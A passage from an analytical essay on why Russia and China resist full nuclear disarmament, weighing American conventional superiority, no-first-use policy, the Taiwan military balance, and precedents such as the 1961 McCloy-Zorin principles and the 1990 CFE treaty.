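His condition, general and complete disarmament, is also much harder to meet than the one Putin set at Sarov, which Russia could try to satisfy by building missiles. General and complete disarmament would depend on nearly every other government and would require Russia to shrink an army that has grown since 2022. A government that wanted to keep its nuclear weapons indefinitely could therefore safely support it.

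Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, had expected Russia to repeat its old position. He noted in the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026) that countries without nuclear weapons would criticise all the nuclear powers for failing to disarm, and that Moscow planned to deflect this criticism by blaming the West. Belousov's complaint about Western superiority was therefore diplomatically useful, whether or not it was sincere.

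### Did Russia ever plan to outgrow its nuclear weapons?

In January 2000 Putin, then Russia's acting president, signed a new National Security Concept, the country's statement of general security policy. Gormley reported in 2009 that the Concept called reliance on nuclear weapons temporary, and that new cruise missiles and other precision weapons were due to end Russia's predominant reliance on nuclear weapons by 2020. But the full text (Russian Federation 2000) contains no such statement and sets no time limit on the role of nuclear weapons. It cites poor training, too little money and other countries' technological lead, and calls for a revival of Russia's military strength.

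Gormley took the claim from a chapter that Sokov had co-written. In an earlier article, *Why Do States Rely on Nuclear Weapons?* (2002), Sokov interpreted the concept and the military doctrine of April 2000 as treating nuclear weapons as a cheap stopgap until Russia could afford modern conventional ones. He may be right about what officials intended. But Russia broke no promise in the concept by continuing to rely on nuclear weapons after 2020, although Putin's remark at Sarov came closer to being a promise.

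The concept did lower the threshold for nuclear use. Its 1997 predecessor had reserved nuclear weapons for an attack that threatened Russia's existence as a sovereign state. The new version allowed their use to repel an armed attack once other means had failed. Sokov (2000), in *Russia's New National Security Concept*, traced the change to the 1999 Kosovo war, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 11 weeks without UN Security Council approval. Moscow was fighting its own separatists in Chechnya and feared that NATO could attack Russia next.

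That summer the Russian military rehearsed such a war in an exercise called Zapad-99. In the scenario, NATO attacked Kaliningrad, a Russian enclave between Poland and Lithuania, and Russia's conventional forces held out for at most three days. Russia then simulated firing four nuclear cruise missiles, two at military targets in Europe and two at the United States. The exercise suggests that Russian commanders expected to lose a conventional war against NATO.

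American attempts at reassurance could make matters worse. Sokov heard American officers tell their Russian counterparts that nobody in his right mind would attack a nuclear power. The Russians took this to mean that the United States would have attacked if Russia had not had nuclear weapons.

Yet Russia's reliance on nuclear weapons rose and fell repeatedly while its army remained in poor shape. It rose in 1996 and 1997, when NATO was preparing to admit new members in Eastern Europe. It fell after two agreements in the spring of 1997. One set up a forum for NATO and Russia to consult each other, and the other raised the prospect of a treaty covering American long-range conventional cruise missiles. Reliance rose again over Kosovo, then fell from 2000, when Russian planners decided that Chechnya and the Taliban were more urgent threats than NATO.

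Sokov concludes that conventional weakness is neither sufficient nor necessary to make a state rely on nuclear weapons. In his view, a state relies on them only if it faces what it sees as an acute threat, believes nuclear weapons would be useful against that threat, and either lacks other means of protection or finds conventional forces too expensive. He points out that in 2002 the United States was discussing new nuclear weapons for attacking bunkers, although it had the strongest conventional forces in the world.

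### Russia gets its precision missiles

Russia built the weapons that Putin wanted. In late 2015 its bombers, ships and submarines fired long-range conventional cruise missiles at targets in Syria. If American superiority in such weapons was the main reason Russia relied on nuclear weapons, that reliance should have fallen as Russia caught up.

One way to measure Russia's reliance on nuclear weapons against conventional attack is by the threshold, meaning how serious such an attack would have to be before Russia might use them. Russia has changed this threshold several times in its official documents.

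| Document | Conventional attack that might bring a nuclear response |
|---|---|
| Security concept, 1997 | One that threatens Russia's existence as a sovereign state |
| Security concept, January 2000 | An armed attack, once other means have failed |
| Military doctrine, April 2000 | A large-scale attack, in a situation critical to national security |
| Military doctrine, 2010 | One that threatens the existence of the state |
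| Nuclear deterrence policy, 2020 | One that threatens the existence of the state, or that hits key sites and so disrupts nuclear retaliation |
| Nuclear deterrence policy, 2024 | One that critically threatens sovereignty or territorial integrity, or that hits those key sites |

Russia raised its threshold for nuclear use in 2010, as the argument predicts, but this was too early for the new missiles to explain, since only the short-range Iskander was in service. Russian generals may have been anticipating stronger conventional forces. Yuri Baluyevsky, while chief of the General Staff, had said that a new doctrine should take account of the recovery in Russia's conventional forces. Russia lowered the threshold in 2024, although it had far more precision missiles than in 2010.

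Other evidence suggests that the new missiles did make some difference. A commander with conventional missiles could wait longer before using nuclear ones. The 2014 military doctrine introduced the idea of non-nuclear deterrence, and in 2017 Shoigu spoke of a gradual shift towards it. The 1999 Zapad exercise had included simulated nuclear strikes on Western targets, but observers of the 2017 exercise did not report any. According to the NATO Defense College, articles in *Military Thought*, the leading Russian defence journal, described tasks for precision weapons in the "pre-nuclear phase" of a major war.

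But waiting longer is very different from giving the weapons up. In November 2020, more than eight years after Sarov, Putin told defence officials that nuclear forces remained the "primary, key guarantee" of Russia's military security, according to a Kremlin transcript (2020). In 2024, presenting plans to revise the nuclear deterrence policy, he called them the most important guarantee of security and a means of preserving the global balance of power (Interfax, *Putin says necessary to adapt strategic planning documents to current situation*).

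The missiles also make this test harder to interpret, because Russia designed most of them to carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. *Tailor-Surgeon, Soviet and Silovik*, a study of Russian nuclear strategy, describes the ship-launched cruise missile as most likely dual-capable. The programme that was supposed to reduce Russia's need for nuclear weapons therefore also modernised its nuclear arsenal. Sokov had warned in 2002 that new equipment could make "temporary" nuclear missions permanent by making the arsenal better suited to them.

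Owning precision missiles also does little to protect Russia from American ones. Russia can use its cruise missiles to threaten retaliation against a European port, but they don't make its launchers in Siberia harder to find. *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine* (Kaushal and Dolzikova, 2025) argues that Russian fear of a disarming attack became more acute after 2017, just as Russia's own missiles were entering service in numbers. It attributes the increased fear to American precision strike and missile defence, but also to new low-yield nuclear warheads and the collapse of the treaty that had banned medium-range missiles.

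### The war in Ukraine

Russia's rebuilt army did badly in the first year after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Russian forces failed to take Kyiv, withdrew from northern Ukraine within weeks and lost much of the Kharkiv region in September. They fired large numbers of precision missiles without destroying Ukraine's air force or air defences. Russia's failure to defeat a poorer neighbour quickly with conventional forces gave it good reason to doubt that it could hold off NATO without nuclear weapons.

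Kaushal and Dolzikova think the campaign exposed problems in finding targets and planning strikes, and showed that Western air defences worked well. They doubt that Russia could now count on conventional missiles to cripple NATO's most threatening forces in a regional war. They had little direct evidence of what Russian officers think, so they inferred the lessons by comparing pre-war Russian writing with what happened.

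The war also shows Russian strengths. Russia replaced enormous losses of men and equipment, greatly increased its production of missiles and drones, and still holds about a fifth of Ukraine. A country that can do this would be difficult to invade, even in a world without nuclear weapons. Russia is more vulnerable to the kind of long-range missile attack Putin described in 2014.

Russia's nuclear threats depended only partly on how well it was doing in the war. Putin put nuclear forces on special alert in the first days of the invasion, in response to Western condemnation, before it was clear how badly the war would go. His best-known threat came in September 2022, soon after the defeat near Kharkiv, when he promised to use "all the means at our disposal" to defend Russian territory and said this was not a bluff (The Cipher Brief). The September threat fits the idea that Russia uses nuclear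 weapons to make up for conventional weakness, but the earlier alert looks more like an attempt to keep NATO out while Russia attacked.

According to CNA's *Moscow Does Not Believe in Tears* (2024), Russian officials, military analysts and civilian experts were by then debating why such threats had not worked better. Russia widened its threats, although Sokov's reasoning implies that a state should rely less on nuclear weapons when it finds them less useful. Moscow published its new nuclear policy on 19 November 2024, two days after news that the United States would let Ukraine fire American ballistic missiles at targets inside Russia. Russia was using its nuclear policy to answer the kind of conventional precision weapon Putin had complained about, but Ukraine still fired the missiles.

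Russia's military response was a conventional strike on the city of Dnipro on 21 November with a new medium-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, which can also carry nuclear warheads. Putin said the next month that with enough Oreshniks Russia would have almost no need to use nuclear weapons. This was close to what he had said at Sarov twelve years earlier, and he still did not offer to give up any nuclear weapons.

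### Other reasons to keep the weapons

Missile defence was Russia's main complaint when Gormley wrote in 2009. The United States was then planning to put interceptors in Poland, and Putin linked that plan to any cuts in long-range nuclear weapons, although Gormley thought the interceptors could do little against Russian missiles. Obama dropped the plan later that year. In 2013 he also cancelled a later type of interceptor that might have stopped Russian long-range missiles. Russia still turned down further cuts that June, though it could point to NATO's continuing work on other interceptors. In any case, missile defence better explains why Russia is reluctant to make cuts than why it refuses zero.

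NATO's enlargement is harder to separate from American conventional power, because each new member could give American aircraft and missiles a base closer to Moscow. Russia's 2000 security concept listed enlargement among the main external threats. In December 2021 Russia published draft treaties that would have stopped NATO from admitting more members and kept American bombers, warships and ground-launched missiles at a distance. It offered no nuclear reductions in return. These demands suggest that Russia cared at least as much about where American forces were and which countries were allied to Washington as about how accurate American missiles were.

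China may be another reason Russia refuses zero, though one it prefers not to mention. The two countries share a border of more than 4,000 kilometres, and China spends far more on its armed forces. At zero, Russia would face a stronger neighbour as well as a stronger United States. Limits on China's nuclear build-up would improve Russia's security, but Moscow was in no position to press Beijing for them, as the Carnegie Endowment (2014) pointed out.

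Russia has since become even less willing to raise the subject of China's nuclear forces. It used to insist that other nuclear powers join the next round of cuts, but Brookings' *Russia's shifting views of multilateral nuclear arms control with China* describes how it backed away from that demand during Trump's first term and left Washington to press Beijing. Kaushal and Dolzikova found little Russian writing on China's nuclear rise, and what they found was uneasy, possibly because Chinese missiles give the United States a reason to put more of its own in the Pacific, within range of Russia. Moscow's silence is therefore poor evidence that China does not matter, since Russia depends on Chinese trade and would be hurt by speaking openly.

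Russia would have reason to refuse zero for the sake of its status even if its conventional forces matched America's. The 2000 concept listed strengthening Russia's position as a great power among the country's national interests. Baev, in *The Ukraine War*, argues that nuclear weapons underpin that ambition and that parity with the United States is a longstanding principle of Russian strategy. Russia's arsenal gives it a standing alongside the United States and China that its economy does not. According to Dawn, Putin said at Sarov that maintaining the balance of strategic forces was "an obligation before all humanity", which goes beyond claiming that Russia needs protection from Tomahawk missiles. Status also helps to explain why Russia keeps thousands of warheads when a few hundred survivable ones might deter an attack.

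Domestic politics explains the timing of the Sarov remarks better than their content. Putin spoke nine days before a presidential election and was cultivating an image as a leader who would stand up to Washington, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Says He'll Work With West But Won't Roll Over* (2012). That week he had published a 6,500-word campaign article on national security, in which he promised to rearm Russia within ten years (Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Declares His Defense Agenda for the Next Decade*). But he made the same argument in 2013 and 2014, when he faced no election, and Russian specialists had been making it since at least 2000.

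Russia may also raise conditions to avoid negotiating. At a meeting reported by the Carnegie Moscow Center, an American expert suspected that this was why Moscow had earlier demanded that China join the talks. A government can refuse cuts while still claiming to want them if it sets a condition that the other side will certainly reject. Putin could be fairly confident that the United States would not give up its lead in precision weapons.

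American conventional power is probably a real reason for Russia's refusal, but it is unlikely to be the only one. Russian planners worried about it in their own exercises long before Putin cited it in speeches, and the war in Ukraine has given them more cause to worry. Even if the United States scrapped every Tomahawk, a Russia without nuclear weapons would still have China on its border and would lose its main claim to equality with Washington.

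### What evidence would separate these explanations?

The explanations predict different behaviour, so some future Russian decisions would favour one over another.

| Main reason for refusing | What Russia would do if it were true | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| American precision strike | Offer nuclear cuts for specific limits on these missiles | Reliance fell in 1997 after talk of such limits, but NATO made a separate agreement with Russia that spring |
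| Missile defence | Accept cuts once interceptors were limited, even with precision strike unlimited | Russia refused cuts in 2013 after a partial American concession |
| NATO enlargement | Care more about bases and members than about numbers of missiles | The 2021 draft treaties demanded limits on both |
| China | Keep its weapons even if American forces left Europe | Nobody has tested this, and Moscow avoids the subject |
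| Status | Insist on equality with the United States at any level, and refuse zero even with balanced armies | Russia has kept parity with the United States |
| Domestic politics | Soften its position after elections or under a new leader | The position has outlasted three presidential elections |
| Bargaining | Raise a new condition whenever the other side meets an old one | Conditions have broadened since 2012, but the United States has not met the original one |

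The most informative test would be for the United States to offer to limit long-range conventional missiles and ask Russia how many it would accept, where they could be based and what nuclear cuts it would make in return. A government worried mainly about precision strike should have answers ready, while one using the issue to avoid cuts would probably change the subject. Even a successful deal would be stronger evidence that Russia would accept cuts than that it would accept zero, because Russia could agree to it and still keep several hundred warheads for use against China or for prestige.

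Private documents like Poindexter's memorandum to Reagan would be better evidence than any speech, but no comparable paper from Putin's Kremlin has become public.

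## Does the argument still fit China?

China is a harder test of the argument than Russia. Putin has said that Russia needs nuclear weapons because the United States has better conventional ones. Chinese officials do not say this about China, and their declared policy rules out using nuclear weapons to offset a conventional disadvantage. China's conventional forces have also improved so much since Obama's Prague speech that the United States may now be the weaker side near China's coast.

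### What does China officially ask for?

China has called for a complete ban on nuclear weapons since it first tested one in 1964. Its State Council Information Office restated the policy in a November 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. China wants every nuclear-weapon state to promise not to keep its weapons permanently, and to agree on a treaty abolishing them. The United States and Russia, which have the largest arsenals, would first make "drastic and substantive reductions". The other nuclear-weapon states would join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe". The paper gives no date or number of warheads.

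It also sets no condition about the balance of conventional forces. Its section on conventional weapons deals with small arms, the arms trade and landmines. Elsewhere the government objects to American intermediate-range missiles in Asia, which carry conventional warheads, and urges Washington to stop deploying them, but it does not make their removal a condition of nuclear disarmament.

Chinese diplomats took the same position at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in 2026. In *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I (Nuclear Disarmament)*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs accused "a certain nuclear superpower" of waging wars and seeking "absolute strategic advantage". That phrase could cover conventional power, but most of the statement's examples are nuclear, such as low-yield warheads and preparations for fighting a nuclear war. The delegation asked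 for an end to destabilising missile defences, the return of nuclear weapons deployed abroad, and a treaty against using nuclear weapons first.

In its national report to the conference, *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that cuts by the largest powers would prepare the way for "general and complete nuclear disarmament". That phrase covers only nuclear weapons, whereas Russia, at the same conference, tied abolition to general and complete disarmament, which would include armies and navies. Two working papers that China submitted in 2024 were about no first use and guarantees for countries without nuclear weapons, according to the white paper.

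China's silence about conventional forces does not prove that it would accept zero. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) notes that Beijing has avoided serious talks by invoking the "special and primary" responsibility of the states with the largest arsenals. While the American and Russian arsenals are much larger than its own, China does not have to say what it would want in return for giving up its last hundred warheads. It also endorses undiminished security for all, a principle it could later use to bring up the conventional balance.

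### What do Chinese specialists say?

Perkovich and Acton hinted in 2008 that China might want to keep nuclear weapons to balance American conventional power, even if the United States gave up its own. Pan Zhenqiang, a retired Chinese major general, called this a misperception in a reply that Perkovich and Acton published the following year. He wrote that China did not intend its nuclear weapons to make up for conventional inferiority, and that its position depended on America's nuclear arsenal, missile defences and intentions. Pan listed eight steps that the United States and Russia should take towards abolition, and none of them would limit conventional forces. He accepted the argument for Russia, however, because he thought that giving up nuclear weapons would deprive it of its most reliable means of dealing with American and NATO conventional forces.

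Pan also worried about enforcing a ban against the United States. He asked whether anyone could impose sanctions on it or use force against it if it broke the ban and rebuilt its nuclear weapons. The United States might bomb a weaker country that cheated, but no country could do the same to the United States. American conventional superiority would therefore make enforcement one-sided, a problem even for a state that had never relied on nuclear weapons to offset that superiority.

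Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, gives a different account of Chinese thinking. In *A Response to Lewis A. Dunn's Proposal*, Zhao (2018) discusses an American expert's plan to remove nuclear weapons from national strategies by 2045, before physically abolishing them. Zhao writes that Russia and China have some of the world's best conventional forces but worry that they would be at a disadvantage without nuclear weapons, because American forces are better. The Obama administration kept investing in non-nuclear weapons that would preserve this advantage, which Zhao thinks helped persuade most decision-makers in Moscow and Beijing that Obama's disarmament policy was empty or even deceptive.

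Zhao quotes no officials on this point, so the claim is an informed judgement about what they think. It conflicts with Pan's account less than it first appears to, because a government can rule out using nuclear weapons against a conventional attack and still expect to be worse off without them.

### Does no first use rule out an offset?

Taken literally, China's no-first-use pledge contradicts the argument's first premise. China promises not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances", so it would not respond with them even to a devastating American conventional attack. Its arsenal would serve only to deter nuclear attacks and threats. Zero would end both and remove a much larger American arsenal. On this reading, China has more to gain from zero than almost any other nuclear-armed state.

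China also made the pledge in 1964 despite having good reason not to, since its army was poorly equipped and faced serious conventional threats. Zhao attributes the decision partly to concern for China's image and partly to a sense of moral responsibility. *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (Li and Zhao 2016), a collection of essays mostly by Chinese experts, describes a belief that the best way to abolish nuclear weapons is to start by restricting their use. But after border clashes with the Soviet Union in 1969, the Chinese military proposed tactical nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet invasion, according to *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026).

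China probably still intends to keep its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Cheng (2025) reports in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, a study for the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, that Chinese missile crews rehearse launching after an enemy nuclear strike, including in radioactive contamination. China has traditionally stored its warheads apart from its missiles, and it still deploys very few warheads. Cheng finds that Chinese experts who want to drop the pledge are still a minority.

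Chinese military writers have nevertheless left room for exceptions to the no-first-use pledge. A 2004 manual for the missile force lists conventional attacks on nuclear sites, energy infrastructure and major cities among the situations in which China might make nuclear threats. The manual still upholds the pledge, and Cheng notes that the passage could be a bluff to deter conventional attacks. But she thinks Chinese leaders would consider breaking the pledge if the survival of their government were at stake. An American president planning to overthrow that government with conventional bombing could not be sure that China would keep the pledge. China's nuclear arsenal therefore offsets some of America's conventional advantage, although China does not claim that it does.

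China's no-first-use pledge is hardest to sustain when conventional weapons threaten the country's nuclear force. Yao Yunzhu, another retired Chinese general whom Cheng cites, says that some opponents of the pledge fear that conventional strikes and missile defences could together neutralise China's deterrent. If American cruise missiles destroyed half of China's nuclear missiles, the pledge, read literally, would forbid China to use the other half. Supporters reply that Russia dropped its pledge in 1993 and NATO expanded anyway.

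Pan also argued in 2018 that China should keep the pledge because abandoning it would require a much larger arsenal. China has since been building one (Mount 2024), so the pledge may not last. China could also break the pledge by accident. Cheng believes that China is preparing to launch some missiles on warning of a nuclear attack, before the incoming warheads explode. If its radar operators mistook conventional missiles for nuclear ones, China would use nuclear weapons first while believing that it was retaliating.

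### What did China use instead?

For decades China had weaker conventional forces than the United States and did not threaten to use nuclear weapons first. It still needed a way to discourage American intervention in a war over Taiwan. Cunningham's *Under the Nuclear Shadow* draws on hundreds of Chinese-language sources and interviews with more than 50 Chinese experts to explain how China tried to do this.

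Most nuclear-armed states in this position have either built conventional forces strong enough to win or threatened to use nuclear weapons first. China could not build such forces quickly, and its leaders doubted that another nuclear power would believe a threat of first use. They chose what Cunningham calls strategic substitution. China kept its nuclear weapons for retaliation and acquired accurate conventional missiles, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons. These were quicker to build than a navy to match America's, and they were far less destructive than nuclear weapons, so threats to use them were more believable.

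Two crises prompted these choices. In 1995 the United States gave Taiwan's president a visa, and China responded by test-firing missiles into the Taiwan Strait. The crisis convinced Chinese leaders that they had to prepare for American intervention. That December they decided to build more conventionally armed missiles, able to hit American forces in the region as well as Taiwan. China turned to cyber weapons after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The United States said the bombing was an accident, but many Chinese leaders still think it was deliberate. China then invested in anti-satellite weapons and tested one in 2007.

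Nuclear weapons were a lower priority. As the Cold War ended, Chinese leaders debated whether they were becoming obsolete, and they downgraded several missile bases that had too few personnel or only short-range weapons. China, the weaker state, answered American conventional power mainly with non-nuclear weapons, which is strong evidence against the simplest version of the argument. It would keep all of these non-nuclear weapons at nuclear zero. China has come closer to Sauer's proposal for conventional deterrents than most other nuclear-armed states have.

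But the substitutes get some of their force from nuclear weapons. An attack on satellites or computer networks that also serve America's nuclear forces could start a nuclear war, and that danger is part of the pressure on Washington. Cunningham describes China as daring its opponent to cross the nuclear threshold first. China's ability to retaliate makes that step dangerous for the United States. At zero, the same attack would still do damage, but neither side would have to fear a nuclear exchange.

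China may also be losing confidence in some of the substitutes. Cunningham reports that Chinese military analysts have noticed that cyberattacks were not decisive in Ukraine. The United States has invested in its space forces to reduce the effect of attacks on its satellites. She thinks that if the substitutes stopped working, China might give more thought to nuclear threats, although it might also see the substitutes as a successful stopgap until it had finished modernising its conventional forces.

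### Conventional and nuclear forces have grown together

China's conventional forces are now much closer to America's in strength. According to Erickson (2025), the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military, released in December 2025, confirms that China has deployed a conventional version and an anti-ship version of the DF-27, a ballistic missile with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres. A conventional missile with that range could reach Hawaii or Alaska. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) quotes the Pentagon's finding that China's satellites have "dramatically increased" its ability to track and target American forces.

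A Washington consultancy found that China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States does, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. The comparison doesn't include the rest of either country's military budget.

The table below shows how conventional and nuclear forces have grown together. The latest carrier figures come from Air Force Times' *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (2025), the satellite figure from Breaking Defense, and the nuclear figures from Zhang.

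| | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | 1 in the mid-2010s | 3, with 9 expected by 2035 |
| Surveillance satellites in orbit | 2018 level | 3 times as many by January 2024 |
| Nuclear warheads | About 290 in 2019 | About 620 in 2026 |
| Missile silos in three new desert fields | None in 2019 | About 320 |

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate slightly fewer warheads, about 600, with more in production. They also report that on 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine apparently fired a JL-2 missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific, the missile's first full-range test. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, although it found that production had slowed in 2024.

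China more than doubled its nuclear arsenal in seven years, even as its conventional force improved. If it had kept nuclear weapons to compensate for conventional weakness, it should have needed them less as that force improved. Russia, which already had thousands of warheads, also kept its nuclear weapons after it acquired precision missiles, but China chose to build hundreds more.

### Why is China building more nuclear weapons?

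Zhang thinks China is applying to the United States the standard it once applied to the Soviet Union. In the 1980s Chinese leaders stopped expanding the arsenal once it could hit Soviet cities. Most of China's missiles could not reach the continental United States, but the two countries were then close to being allies. After 2011 Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary, and it settled the size of the new force during Xi's military reforms of 2015 and 2016. In Zhang's account, Beijing's main worry was that too few warheads would survive an American attack and get past missile defences.

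Other evidence supports this. *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (Rust, 2025) notes that Chinese analysts have long given American missile defence as a main reason for enlarging the arsenal. The white paper also describes efforts to improve early warning, survivability and the ability of missiles to penetrate defences. CSIS's *How is China Modernizing its Nuclear Forces?* includes America's conventional precision strikes in the 1991 Gulf War among the events that influenced China's efforts to protect its missiles. China's new silos fit the argument less well because satellites can easily find them, although attacking 320 of them would take many missiles.

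A second explanation is that China wants to be freer to fight over Taiwan. Cheng cites Gerald Brown, an American analyst who thinks the buildup is meant to deter foreign intervention and give China more room to use its conventional forces. A stronger navy makes a war over Taiwan more feasible, and a larger nuclear arsenal makes it riskier for the United States to use nuclear weapons if it is losing that war. China would then expand its conventional and nuclear forces together because each makes the other more useful.

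Zhao puts more weight on politics. According to Semafor's summary of Zhao's view in *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*, Beijing thought China's apparent weakness was encouraging American assertiveness, and it wanted to shake Washington's confidence in its own dominance. According to a paper from Tsinghua University's CISS, conventional incidents, including the Belgrade bombing, shaped China's sense of threat after the Cold War, but the role of China's nuclear weapons did not change.

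Internal politics may also have removed restraints on China's nuclear expansion. Cheng reports Zhao's view that the circle around Xi became more closed and loyalty-based, leaving less room for debate. Foreign Affairs' *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* adds that purges in the Rocket Force, which operates most of China's nuclear weapons, have made generals less willing to support arms control. In 2018 Zhao already saw some projects, such as a new long-range bomber, as driven more by money and technology than by need.

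The white paper says little about Beijing's motives, and according to Zhao, even many senior Chinese officials do not know them. Zhang's explanation best fits what China says and much of what it is building. But a few hundred survivable warheads might satisfy the old standard, so his explanation will become less convincing if China keeps building well beyond 1,000 warheads while American defences stay limited.

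These explanations lead to different answers about zero. If China mainly fears a disarming attack, it has reason to refuse low numbers but not zero. If it wants nuclear weapons to keep the United States from using its own over Taiwan, a verified zero would serve the same purpose. If it sees a large arsenal as part of being a great power, it would refuse zero even if its conventional forces were the strongest in the world.

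### Have the roles reversed around Taiwan?

If China would win a conventional war near its own coast, the United States and its allies may be the ones that need nuclear weapons to make up for weaker conventional forces. China's proposed no-first-use treaty would then favour the side with the stronger local forces, as Brezhnev's pledge did in Europe. Pan argued in 2009 that Washington, not Beijing, would seriously consider using nuclear weapons first in a war over Taiwan.

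Defense Priorities' *Raising the minimum* explains that Washington avoids a no-first-use pledge because it has many allies and wants to be able to answer a conventional attack on them with nuclear weapons. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2024) argues that ending this protection, as China demands, would leave the United States and its allies open to attack. The Arms Control Association notes that Washington has justified new missiles in Asia largely as a response to China's perceived lead in conventional long-range strike. American officials thus complain about China much as Putin complained about the United States at Sarov.

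Japan has even more reason to worry, because it is close to China and has no nuclear weapons. Zhao wrote in 2018 that Japan would need much more trust in China to give up American nuclear protection, since China's conventional forces were increasingly superior and Beijing was becoming less reluctant to use them in territorial disputes. According to a study reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Japan and South Korea would probably press the United States to make stronger nuclear threats during a war with China, especially if they had already lost forces.

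Most of these sources defend first use or America's nuclear protection of its allies, and do not directly discuss whether the United States should refuse zero. But zero would end both policies, so anyone who thinks they are essential would have to oppose zero or find a substitute.

Taiwan is trying to build a conventional substitute for the US nuclear threat. Hunter's *The changing global politics of nuclear weapons* describes a growing arsenal of Taiwanese-made weapons that could defeat an invasion or blockade. Taiwan now makes 64 per cent of the military equipment it buys. If it could hold off China with conventional weapons, the United States would have less need to threaten nuclear use. But Hunter is describing what these weapons could do in the future, and nobody has tested them against a Chinese attack.

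The United States might also lose less at zero than its allies fear. A war over Taiwan would not threaten American survival, so by Acton and Panda's reasoning, American nuclear threats there are not very believable. Pifer's case that abolition could strengthen American guarantees to allies applies here.

China's advantage is also mainly regional. The military balance has shifted furthest in its favor where a war is most likely. But the United States still has 11 aircraft carriers and a much longer reach, and China would have reason to fear both in a world without nuclear weapons.

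China's missiles would cause a further dispute. The DF-26, which can reach American bases on Guam, can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and Zhao notes that both versions reportedly use the same missile body. If China kept its conventional DF-26s after abolition, the United States would worry that China could quickly fit them with nuclear warheads, but giving them up would deprive China of some of the weapons it built to offset American conventional power.

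The United States and China could therefore each refuse nuclear zero because of the other's conventional forces. Washington could cite the military balance around Taiwan, and Beijing could cite the American bombers and submarines within reach of Chinese cities.

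## What could make the imbalance acceptable?

Governments have tried several remedies for conventional imbalances, and analysts have proposed more. The oldest is to abolish armies along with nuclear weapons.

### Disarming everything together

In the summer of 1961, John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, and Valerian Zorin, a Soviet diplomat, negotiated principles for general and complete disarmament. Zorin and Stevenson (1961) presented the resulting *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* to the UN General Assembly on 20 September. Under it, states would keep only the non-nuclear forces they needed for internal order and would supply troops for a UN peace force. They would disband all other forces, close their bases and military schools, and stop military spending.

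Disarmament would proceed in stages with time limits, and each stage would begin only after inspectors had verified the one before. No government could veto an inspection. The fifth principle requires every measure to be balanced so that no state or group of states could "gain military advantage" at any stage.

The two sides had already disagreed about inspection. The Americans wanted inspectors to check the weapons a country kept as well as those it destroyed, and Zorin called this espionage. If inspectors checked only the destroyed weapons, a country could scrap a thousand tanks in front of them while hiding two thousand more.

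The Soviet Union and the United States also disagreed about the order of cuts. United Nations records list a Soviet draft treaty of March 1962 and an American outline of April. The Soviet draft would have eliminated nuclear missiles and bombers and closed foreign bases in the first stage, removing America's main advantages early. The American outline would have cut major weapons by 30 per cent in the first stage and halved the rest in the second. A side with 1,000 missiles facing one with 500 would have had 700 to its rival's 350 after the first stage and 350 to 175 after the second, keeping its two-to-one lead until the final stage.

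According to Sliwon's *Lessons Learned* (2015), diplomats decided after several years that general and complete disarmament was unrealistic. They turned to narrower measures, such as limits on nuclear testing, and from 1968 they usually negotiated over nuclear and conventional weapons separately. General and complete disarmament remained a long-term aspiration in annual UN resolutions. A later UN plan, summarised by GAO, made nuclear weapons the first priority for disarmament, ahead of conventional weapons and armed forces.

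Even if every state carried out the 1961 principles, some would still be stronger than others. China would need more police than any of its neighbours, and the United States would still have the engineers and factories to rebuild an air force. The UN peace force would become the strongest army in the world, so governments would have to agree on who commanded it. Under the UN's current rules, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto the force's use.

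The 1962 proposals were specific enough to negotiate over because both governments set out stages and cuts. Neither of the Russian ambassador's speeches at the 2026 review conference included a comparable plan to support Russia's demand. The 1961 principles also called for early agreement on partial measures, without waiting for the full programme. A government that delays nuclear cuts until armies are abolished is therefore going against the principles that gave general and complete disarmament its authority. Russia now seems to use the idea mainly to postpone nuclear cuts.

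### Limiting conventional forces

The best precedent for a more modest approach is the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in November 1990. It gave each alliance the same ceilings between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains: 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters.

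Equal ceilings required much larger cuts from the Warsaw Pact than from NATO. On NATO's count from the late 1980s, the Pact would have had to give up about 31,500 tanks, while NATO could have added 3,600. On the Soviet count, the Pact would have had to give up about 39,500 and NATO about 10,700. By the end of 1995 the parties had destroyed or converted more than 52,000 weapons under inspection.

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe shows that a stronger side can agree to give up its lead. But Gorbachev wanted to spend less on the army and had already announced in 1988 that he would withdraw 10,000 tanks from the region. By 1990 the new governments of Eastern Europe were asking Soviet troops to leave. The United States is under no comparable pressure to give up its lead today.

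Moscow also looked for ways around the limits. Before signing, the Soviet military moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the ceilings did not apply. It transferred several army divisions to the navy and argued that the treaty did not cover them, but backed down after Western protests.

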